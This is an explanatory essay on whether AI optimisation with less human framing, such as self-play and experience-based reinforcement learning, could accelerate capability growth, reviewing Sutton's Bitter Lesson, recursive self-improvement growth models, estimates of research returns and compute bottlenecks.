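# Could machine optimisation free of human assumptions speed up the growth of AI capabilities?

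## What the claim says and who has made it

Engineers can train a computer program to play the board game Go by adjusting it until its moves resemble those in records of expert games. Or they can give it only the rules and the result of each finished game, and have it play against itself until it gets good. The AI company DeepMind used the second method for AlphaZero. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from only the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go the same way and became stronger than the DeepMind program that had started by copying people.

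Some researchers expect this to hold far beyond board games. People supply today's AI systems with examples, learning methods, a language to reason in and a measure of success. These researchers think this help also constrains the systems, and that a system that optimised its own performance without it could gain capability much faster.

### Terms

An optimisation process is any procedure that repeatedly changes a system and keeps the changes that raise a score. The usual example is training a neural network, in which an algorithm makes small changes to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Other examples are evolutionary search, which generates variants of a design and discards the worse ones, and automated research, in which AI systems run experiments on AI systems. The score can be based on, for example, a game result, a passed test or a checked proof.

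In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earned a higher score. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define the term a little more broadly, as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error, whether or not the system's weights change. Most of the recent argument comes from these two researchers. David Silver led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning and holds a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

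Human framing here means a constraint that people put on an optimisation process. A related phrase, "outside-in", is not an established technical term, but it refers to describing, designing or judging a system in human concepts applied from outside it, rather than in terms of whatever its own optimisation finds useful. A chess programmer who writes in a bonus for controlling the centre is working from the outside in. It would not be outside-in if the program came to favour a pattern of pieces that players have no name for because positions with that pattern tend to win.

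Human framing enters in four places, and a system can be free of it in one while depending on it heavily in another.

Human assumptions enter most visibly through the training examples. Large language models learn first from text that people wrote, then usually from answers that people wrote or preferred. The standard alternative is self-play, in which the system generates its own practice by playing against copies of itself or setting problems for them.

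People also choose the learning methods. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) sort systems by which of five things they can change about themselves: weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Through the 2010s, they write, practical systems improved only their weights, and people mostly fixed the rest. Newer systems also generate training data and judge their own outputs. Weston and Foerster considered systems that redesign their own architecture and code to be at an early stage. Their scale ends with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems and can change all five.

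Current models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in words before they answer. Silver and Sutton accept that a model that can add text to its own input can in principle carry out any algorithm, but they think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for this. One alternative is latent reasoning, which takes place in the network's internal vectors of numbers instead of in words.

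The last part is the score, which may come from a person who rates an answer as good or bad, or from a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a program can check reliably and easily. Silver and Sutton make a slightly different distinction, between "human prejudgement" and rewards grounded in consequences. An expert who marks a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it was good supplies a grounded reward, even though that reward also comes from a human.

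This last kind of framing is hard to remove completely. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes reinforcement learning as maximising a reward set by the person training the model. People also chose winning as AlphaZero's objective and designed its learning algorithm. The Go contrast removes human examples but leaves most of the other framing in place, so "free of human assumptions" is best read as a direction of development, since no existing system has removed them all.

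### Three things "speed up" can mean

Capability growth is the change over time in what a system can do at a given cost, measured on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers often express part of it as an increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A training method that achieves the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute on the same hardware.

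Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of capability per dollar doubles every year under present methods. Somebody then removes a human assumption from those methods.

Capability might jump fourfold and then go on doubling every year as before. This one-off gain would put the new system two years ahead of the old trend, and its lead would stay at two years. Alternatively, research might become more productive, cutting the doubling time from twelve months to six. At this faster rate, capability would grow 64-fold in three years instead of eightfold, and the gap would keep widening.

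In self-amplifying growth, each gain raises later research productivity by more than the rising difficulty of the work lowers it, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits would intervene well before that, but this is why people who worry about this case, or hope for it, treat it as a different kind of growth.

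When a program beats its human-trained predecessor, it has reached a higher level of skill by the end of training. But a single comparison of finished systems cannot show whether the next improvement will come sooner.

These distinctions make the claim testable. It holds that, given equal computing power and spending, a version of an optimisation process with less human framing in at least one of the four places will raise capability on a fixed set of tasks faster than the original, and will keep doing so. In the stronger form of the claim, gains in capability also speed up further gains. The claim fails if the lead appears once and then stays constant, or if the version with more human framing catches up when both get more computation. A slow start would not refute it, since its main advocates expect one. If the advantage were confined to verifiable tasks, the claim would still hold but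 would cover much less, because a great deal of useful work can't be checked easily and reliably.

### Where the claim comes from

The feedback loop is the oldest part of the claim. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (passage reprinted by Gizmodo).

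Going from "could design better machines" to "explosion" requires a further premise, that the difficulty of improvement does not grow faster than the designers' ability. Growth models state this condition formally. Good did not argue that human assumptions stand in the way. He thought almost the reverse about the first such machine, because people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design it.

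That half of the claim comes from Sutton (2019), who reviewed seventy years of AI research in a short, widely cited essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, and saw one pattern in it. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term but later leads to a plateau. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that relies on search and learning, the two families of methods that keep improving as computation grows. Sutton's cases are computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game, and Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

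The main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it improves every year, while a method that depends on human insight improves only when somebody has a new one. Researchers who work on one kind of method also have less time for the other. Sutton adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He recommends building in only the "meta-methods" that can discover things, and says the search for good approximations should be done "by our methods, not by us".

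The essay is only suggestive evidence about speed, because it contains no measured rates and Sutton picked its cases in hindsight. Its second observation is also evidence against quick gains, since a researcher who strips out human knowledge should expect to fall behind at first. The winning methods still included some human design. By Sutton's own account, modern vision networks use convolution (applying the same filter across the whole image) and certain built-in invariances. The lesson is about how much to build in. It implies faster progress only while computation keeps getting cheaper, and it does not require a feedback loop.

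Silver and Sutton extended the argument to language models. They wrote in 2025 that the knowledge training can extract from human data was approaching a limit in mathematics, coding and science, and that progress driven by that data alone was slowing. They propose using data that an agent produces by acting in an environment. Unlike a fixed collection, this data gets better as the agent gets stronger. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

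They also think human framing limits how capable an agent can become. An agent that learns from human ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate, and an agent that learns to reason from human writing inherits the errors in that writing. They suggest that an agent trained this way 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world, rather than further imitation, could have corrected it.

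Silver and Sutton make concessions that their paper's admirers tend to leave out. They say that human-centred methods drove rapid progress and that human data gave AI its breadth, whereas reinforcement learning without human data had mastered games and simulators but failed to carry over to open-ended problems. AlphaProof itself began with human proofs. Silver and Sutton also note that learning from physical experience takes as long as the physical events do, so a drug trial cannot finish overnight, and they call this a possible "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. They argue with some confidence that AI will eventually reach a higher level of capability, but are less confident that it will improve faster.

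Sutton went further in a talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. He said that true superintelligence must break completely with human preconceptions, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026). Sutton considers even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics to be features of one particular world, which an agent should discover for itself from its actions, observations and rewards. He also wants the agent to define its own subproblems. This is more radical than removing examples, because in most current training people decide what the system should practise.

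His proposed design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), has a procedure for this. According to an abstract MIT CSAIL published for a talk on it, the five steps are to create a new feature, pose the subproblem of achieving it, learn to solve the subproblem, learn a model of what the solution leads to, and plan with that model. A household robot might, without being told that doors matter, come to represent "the door is open" as a feature, practise getting doors open, learn what tends to follow, and then use "open the door" as a single move in a longer plan. 胡 also reports Sutton admitting that nobody can build OaK yet, and that artificial general intelligence may be five, ten or even twenty years away.

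### The firms and their stake

Both men have founded companies on the idea. Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. According to Stanciuc, it had no product in June. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe a system with no pre-training, imitation or human data, and call the bet "genuinely contrarian".

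Sutton launched Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed in the week of the Shanghai talk. At the launch he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). In November the firm announced an investment of undisclosed size. Sequoia Capital, which also backs Ineffable, was one of three lead investors (BetaKit, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*).

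So the most prominent advocates now stand to gain financially if others believe them. Sutton set out the view seven years before he had a company, so money does not explain it, but money may influence statements about how close success is. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, conducted by Huang and Lin, Sutton called his goal of a unified, continually learning mind "within reach".

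The same interview shows that the two firms' approaches differ somewhat. Javed accepts pre-training on any amount of human data, but objects that the model stops learning afterwards. Sutton says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it should complement learning. He sees large language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they absorbed enormous amounts of computation but were then limited by the finite size of the internet. Of the two programmes, only Ineffable's comes close to a pure test of removing human examples.

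### The case for keeping human knowledge

The opposing position starts from the premise that human knowledge is what makes present systems learn quickly, which supporters of the claim concede. Silver himself, in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut". A system that gives up the shortcut needs computation and time to rediscover what the data already contained.

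Alfred Lin put the point to Sutton and Javed in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said the human brain has hardly changed in 10,000 years, but a child at school can take in 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge far faster than experience could teach it. Javed replied that exposure to human culture can be part of an agent's experience, and that current systems lack the skill people use to go beyond what they were taught, which is forming new abstractions and planning with them. That is a fair answer about how people discover new knowledge, but it doesn't rebut Lin's point that people learn existing knowledge much faster by being taught.

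A small experiment gives some idea of how much built-in assumptions can save. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a program without a neural network. It searches for short programs that solve the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, using pattern-matchers that encode "core knowledge" borrowed from cognitive science. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, about level with the top three entries of 2025 on the private ones. It cost less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle, making it more than 5,000 times cheaper than those entries. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the comparison is rough, and the strongest models now score far higher. The result fits rather well with Sutton's second observation, that building in human knowledge helps early on. One score cannot show whether it then leads to a plateau.

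Weston and Foerster make the broader case that fully autonomous self-improvement is neither the safest nor the fastest way to superintelligence. They favour "co-improvement", in which developers build AI systems specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They reason that people and AI systems are currently good at different things, and that AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself unaided. In their account, past advances came from new data and new methods arriving together, as when the AlexNet neural network was trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, and human researchers had to get through many dead ends before each one. They argue that anything that makes those researchers more productive should therefore bring the next such advance sooner.

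Their position paper reports no experiment that compares a joint team with an autonomous system. The argument also weakens with time, as they more or less concede, because they expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, which shrinks the benefit of a human partner. For now, though, it shows that the two sides disagree about what human judgement mostly does to the search. Removing it will slow research down if it mostly steers the search away from dead ends, but will speed research up if it mostly keeps the search among ideas that people already find plausible or makes fast machines wait for slow decisions. Both effects surely exist, and their relative size probably varies from task to task.

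## Growth models: a faster rate and growth that feeds on itself

Economists and AI researchers have built models that treat this disagreement about human judgement as a question about rates. A simple starting point is a ratio from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the book, gives the rate at which a system's intelligence changes as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort.

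The same notes sort the possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence into slow ones (decades or centuries), moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days). Which to expect depends on how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as the system improves. The ratio alone isn't enough to predict the speed, because it holds by definition for any improving system. If the system does research on itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. But recalcitrance probably rises too, since researchers of any kind tend to find the easy improvements first.

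A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance was weak. The case rested mainly on hardware and content "overhangs", meaning stocks of computing power and human writing that an AI system could suddenly put to use. The commenter argued that these were one-off events, so an argument for fast growth would have to rest on a huge rise in optimisation power. A system trained without human examples would also give up the benefit of a content overhang.

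### When growth speeds up

The economist Charles Jones published a more exact model in 1995 to describe how research drives technology, and recent work on AI adapts it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses one version and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use another. Let A be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling A lets the same hardware do twice as much useful work. Let E be research effort. Then:

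growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate is a proportional increase, such as 10 per cent a month. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With research effort held fixed, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The factor k covers everything else that makes research productive.

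While people do the research, E depends mostly on hiring. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E, and folding the constant of proportion into k, gives:

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth feeds on itself. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Researchers usually write the condition for accelerating growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

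If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, so the next takes about 0.93 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.7 months and the tenth just over two. All ten take about 30 months, compared with 40 if every doubling took four months. If λ is 0.35 instead, r falls to 0.7 and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the one before. The tenth takes more than ten months, and all ten take about five and a half years.

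In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years. That result comes from the formula and is not a forecast, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and ideas must get much harder to find as software approaches that limit. An r above 1 also doesn't have to mean a sudden jump. At r = 1.2, software has to improve a thousandfold before the doubling time halves.

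If k triples, perhaps because somebody removes a slow approval step that held up every project, every doubling takes a third as long, and the first takes 40 days. But each doubling still takes 0.93 or 1.11 times as long as the one before, so a process that was slowing down keeps slowing down, only from a higher speed. A larger k therefore makes growth faster without making it self-amplifying. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because an acceleration measured inside a company such as Anthropic could come from a larger k while r is still below 1.

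Older arguments for an explosion often left β out. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a version that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of work, so once AI systems do the work and run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. This is the equation with λ = 1 and β = 0, where no effort is wasted and ideas never get harder to find. Ideas do get harder to find in real industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has required ever more research effort.

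### Delay, human review and Burtsev's ratio

The equation also assumes that every improvement in software returns as extra research at once and in full. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, and then uses four quantities:

- a, the recursive gain, is how much a small rise in capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
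- χ (chi), the operational closure, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system.
- σ (sigma), the frontier hardness, is how quickly further improvement gets harder as capability rises.
- τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement returns as higher research productivity.

The first three combine into a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If R is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. With no delay and a constant σ, this is the same as the earlier condition, with σ in place of β, χa in place of λ, and R equal to r. The general speed of research drops out, as k did.

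The delay does not affect whether R exceeds 1 either, but it limits how fast gains can grow. A small gain has to be built into a new system before it can contribute to the next one, so it grows by at most a factor of R per cycle, a rate of ln R/τ, however quickly the research itself moves. With R = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small gain takes at least about 23 months to double. More chips or researchers cannot raise that limit unless they shorten the cycle or increase R.

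Human review affects both χ and τ. Burtsev lists human review, experimental capacity and secure execution among the bottlenecks that may limit progress as research gets faster. But he separates closure (χ) from autonomy. χ can be high even with many people in the process, provided they assess and adopt AI-generated ideas efficiently. An autonomous process whose outputs fail evaluation or never reach the next model can have a low χ.

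Suppose R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, including two months of human review. Dropping the review shortens τ to four months and raises the limit on amplification by half. But if the reviewers had been catching errors, and a fifth less of the gain survives into the next model without them, R falls to 0.96 and growth no longer feeds on itself. Whether review slows research or sustains its growth therefore depends on how much bad work it stops, which cannot be derived from a growth model.

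Burtsev also simulated several scenarios. Capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the present research paradigm, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He set AGI to arrive after 24 years without feedback, to match expert surveys. The delay is six months, χ starts at 0.5 and rises with capability, and only the parameter a differs between scenarios. His formula gives the highest value of R in each scenario.

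| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The dates mean little, since Burtsev had no direct estimates of a, σ or the path of χ and picked values to cover different kinds of behaviour. Comparing the rows is more useful. In the second row, R never gets near 1, but feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops back well before AGI, but the time to AGI falls by almost half. The threshold of R = 1 therefore matters less than much of the debate implies, because feedback below it can still save a lot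 of time and crossing it need not look like a takeoff.

R falls below 1 again in every scenario that crosses the threshold, because σ grows without limit near the edge of the paradigm. A new architecture or training method could move that edge outward and start another episode.

Improvements also spread between organisations. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three developers each have an R below 1 but share improvements freely, and the group becomes self-amplifying. It gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three closed laboratories, although its research effort is a fifth lower. These numbers are also illustrative.

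### What removing each kind of human framing would change

Human assumptions enter AI development through the training examples, the learning methods, the language used for reasoning and the score being optimised. We can use the growth models to work out what would have to happen for each of these to affect growth. The way they are matched to the models below is inferred from the equations, and nobody has measured it.

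A system that trains without human examples starts with a lower A, which is a one-off loss, but it could benefit from a lower σ. Silver and Sutton think that AI systems are running out of things to learn from human data, which in Burtsev's model would mean that the limit of the paradigm is close. If experience the system generates itself moved that limit outward, the difficulty of improving would rise more slowly. In his formula, for a system halfway to the limit, moving the limit 50% further out halves σ and doubles R. If the new limit turned out to be no further away, the system would have started with a lower A and gained nothing in return.

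Replacing the people who design learning methods also matters because it connects E to A. Without that link there is no feedback loop, however good the methods are. Tadepalli works out how much weaker the effect is when replacement is only partial. AI research consists of many tasks, all of which are necessary, and AI can do only some of them. If the human share of the tasks shrinks too slowly, people become the bottleneck, no matter how productive AI is at the rest.

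Removing people from the work is not enough in that model either. Handing more tasks to AI spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more work without adding any AI researchers. Growth feeds on itself only if the computing power needed to run the AI systems also falls fast enough.

Changing the language a model reasons in has a more limited effect. Suppose a model that reasons in vectors gets twice as much useful thinking out of the same chips as one that reasons in words. E then doubles once, so at λ = 0.6 research goes about one and a half times as fast, but r does not change. To change r, reasoning in vectors would have to keep getting more efficient as the system improved, or make hard ideas easier to find. It could also lower χ if reviewers can no longer follow the reasoning and reject more of the model's output.

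The choice of score involves a trade-off similar to the one for human review. Waiting for people to judge results lengthens τ, and judges who reject good but unfamiliar ideas lower χ. Where a program can check results automatically, it avoids both problems. But if the program rewards the wrong thing, χ still falls, because the apparent gains will not carry over to the next system.

### Estimates of r

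Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If software has improved at a steady rate while effort grew, the right-hand side of the first equation must have stayed constant. This means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

The best-known estimates are in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Their most directly relevant evidence comes from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI compared the fall in computation needed to reach a given accuracy with the number of researchers in the field. Epoch's median for r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency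 of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the computing workforce, which gives an r of 4. They warn readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

The measurements mostly covered training efficiency, so Eth and Davidson then adjusted them. They thought r might be up to twice as high once they counted improvements made after training and methods that let models think faster. New abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. That gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. Because all the historical data came from a period when computing power was growing, they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. As a ratio, 0.5 is as far below 1 as 2 is above it, so the final estimate doesn't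 favour either outcome. The adjustments are also judgements, and each is large enough to change whether r is above or below 1.

Forethought calculated both outcomes assuming the first doubling took a month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that very roughly with the present yearly improvement in leading systems, including the contribution of hardware. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next few take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These changes are steeper than in the worked example above because Forethought ignores duplicated effort, in effect setting λ to 1. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on r, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ.

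The one-month starting point is already a large speed-up from the current doubling time of software efficiency, which Eth and Davidson put at about six months. They expect the doubling time to fall to a month or two once AI can do all the research, because the chips that train a leading model can then run a huge number of copies of it. So in their account, growth first becomes much faster, whether or not it later feeds on itself.

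Later estimates are still close to the threshold. Tadepalli divides r into two conditions, efficiency (how cheaply AI does the research tasks it can do) and capability (how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks), and both must exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Because the ranges only span the published evidence, Tadepalli points out that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

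In 37 per cent of draws from the same simulation, the capability condition held but the efficiency condition failed, so AI took over human tasks fast enough and growth still did not feed on itself. The remaining human tasks were the only obstacle in 7 per cent of draws. If that is right, the cost of running AI is more likely than human involvement to prevent growth from feeding on itself. But the model includes AI that picks research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and such AI is one of the main things advocates hope to get by removing human judgement.

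Cunningham and colleagues asked whether present systems already improve research enough to sustain an acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Gaining a point on it takes roughly 15 per cent more software efficiency. They assume that software and research effort have grown equally fast (r = 1), so each point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive to sustain an acceleration. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If one accepts a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's own staff, productivity rose by about 9 per cent a point over roughly that period. Reaching 15 per cent would have taken a speed-up of nine or ten times, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

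They also think the return per point is rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the return from the latest ones. The calculation is good evidence that the loop did not sustain itself through that period, but rather weak evidence about the next year or two.

### How long could r stay above 1?

Even a correct estimate of r above 1 would describe only the present. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Citing the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), they call it a strong assumption that such growth will last. In finite systems, they write, frictions usually slow growth long before it becomes infinite and bend it into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where that would happen when AI automates AI research. The objection is persuasive against unlimited growth but weaker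 against a few years of acceleration, which could change a great deal before the curve flattened.

Cunningham and colleagues show one way the acceleration could stop early. If a system needs two procedures that start out using equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then making that one use a thousand times less compute only roughly halves the total. They expect such "growth spurts", and think AI will help most where results are cheap to verify, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test. Some procedures also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold.

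Capabilities could follow the same pattern. An AI system might become very good at the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms without improving as much at the broader skills that most work requires. Gains in software efficiency would then lead to further gains, but with little effect on the economy. Narrow gains might also improve broader skills, for instance if the system discovered a way to learn from far less data, but the feedback loop does not guarantee this.

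A further problem is that exponential growth in A produces only linear growth in ability if each equal step in ability takes a doubling of effective compute. On the Epoch index, a doubling of training compute adds about four and a half points, whatever the starting level, so the index would accelerate only if the doublings came faster.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

All the estimates above treat research effort as one quantity. But AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and on fixed hardware, adding researchers does not increase the supply. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer can depend entirely on whether research labour can replace computing power.

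Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a firm uses 2 per cent more compute per researcher. When the elasticity is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, and the condition is still r > 1. When it is below 1, compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then speed up only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then also be enough to cause an explosion.

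At exactly 1, the benefit of extra labour shrinks in proportion to the weight of compute in research. Growth fed on itself in the worked example, where λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, but if compute has a weight of one third, the effective λ falls to 0.4 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. Any weight above one sixth prevents the acceleration.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the mix of compute and staff changed as compute got cheaper. The estimate was 2.58, so labour could replace compute easily. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of leading models, and replaced compute as the input with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can afford. The estimate dropped to −0.10, which is statistically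 indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed much over time. The one-third figure may also be far off, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

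Forethought gives several reasons why experiments might not hold progress back. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, abundant AI labour could design better experiments and stop uninformative ones early, and small tests can stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The first reason holds for experiments of a fixed size, but if researchers use the added efficiency to build stronger frontier models, the number of frontier-scale experiments they can run stays the same, as Whitfill and Wu note. Small tests speed up research by a constant factor but don't change r, unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from them.

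Past progress in software may also have depended on growing hardware. Tadepalli reports a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If only that remainder were available on fixed hardware, r would be about 0.1, using Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because they knew more compute was coming. With fixed hardware, researchers or the AI systems that replaced them might look for other kinds of improvement.

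This bottleneck is a problem for the claim that less human framing means faster growth. Sutton's argument favours search and learning because they can use ever more computation, and self-play replaces human examples with computation. But growth on fixed hardware requires thinking to replace computation. A system that gave up human knowledge would probably need more experiments for each discovery, at least until it had built up knowledge of its own. Continued growth in computing power would ease the bottleneck, but part of the acceleration would then depend on building chips and power stations, which takes longer than improving software.

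### Faster thinking and better thinking

In the models, doing the same work in half the time is the same kind of improvement as doing better work. Hutter argues that speed and intelligence are different, and that what an observer sees depends on where the observer is.

He imagines a virtual society running on computers that keep getting faster, in which neither the inhabitants nor people outside experience an explosion of intelligence. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. Eventually its activity may look to them like noise, partly because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data.

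The worked example shows a milder version of the difference. Suppose each doubling of A makes the AI researchers think twice as fast instead of adding more of them. At r = 1.2, successive doublings take 4, 3.7 and 3.5 months of calendar time. In the researchers' own time, they take 4, 7.5 and 14 months. Progress speeds up by the calendar, even though each doubling takes the researchers almost twice as much thought as the one before.

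If a thinker speeds up and the world it studies does not, it can think for longer about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of its own time. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, but suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. In AI research the observations are experimental results, so his point is another argument for the experiment bottleneck. It applies most strongly where experiments run at the speed of the physical world, as in Silver and Sutton's example of a drug trial, and least in mathematics or programming, where a faster computer also produces results faster.

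Some tasks also have a best possible performance. Extra speed can't improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, and chess has an optimal strategy, although no computer can calculate it in practice. Hutter describes a formal measure of intelligence with an upper bound, based on how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments. He doubts that people are close to that bound but can't rule it out. He also considers an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms, though he gives no calculation. Under the more recent models, such a calculation would need a value for r on fixed hardware and evidence on whether more thinking can replace experiments.

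## Search theory: what human assumptions save and what they cost

In the growth models, one exponent describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Search theory describes the process behind that exponent. A developer who wants a better AI system has to search a huge set of possible designs, trying them out to learn how good they are. A human assumption shrinks that set. For example, the rule that a vision network must use convolution excludes almost every possible network. This saves time if good designs are more common among those that remain, but if the best designs are among those excluded, the search can't find them.

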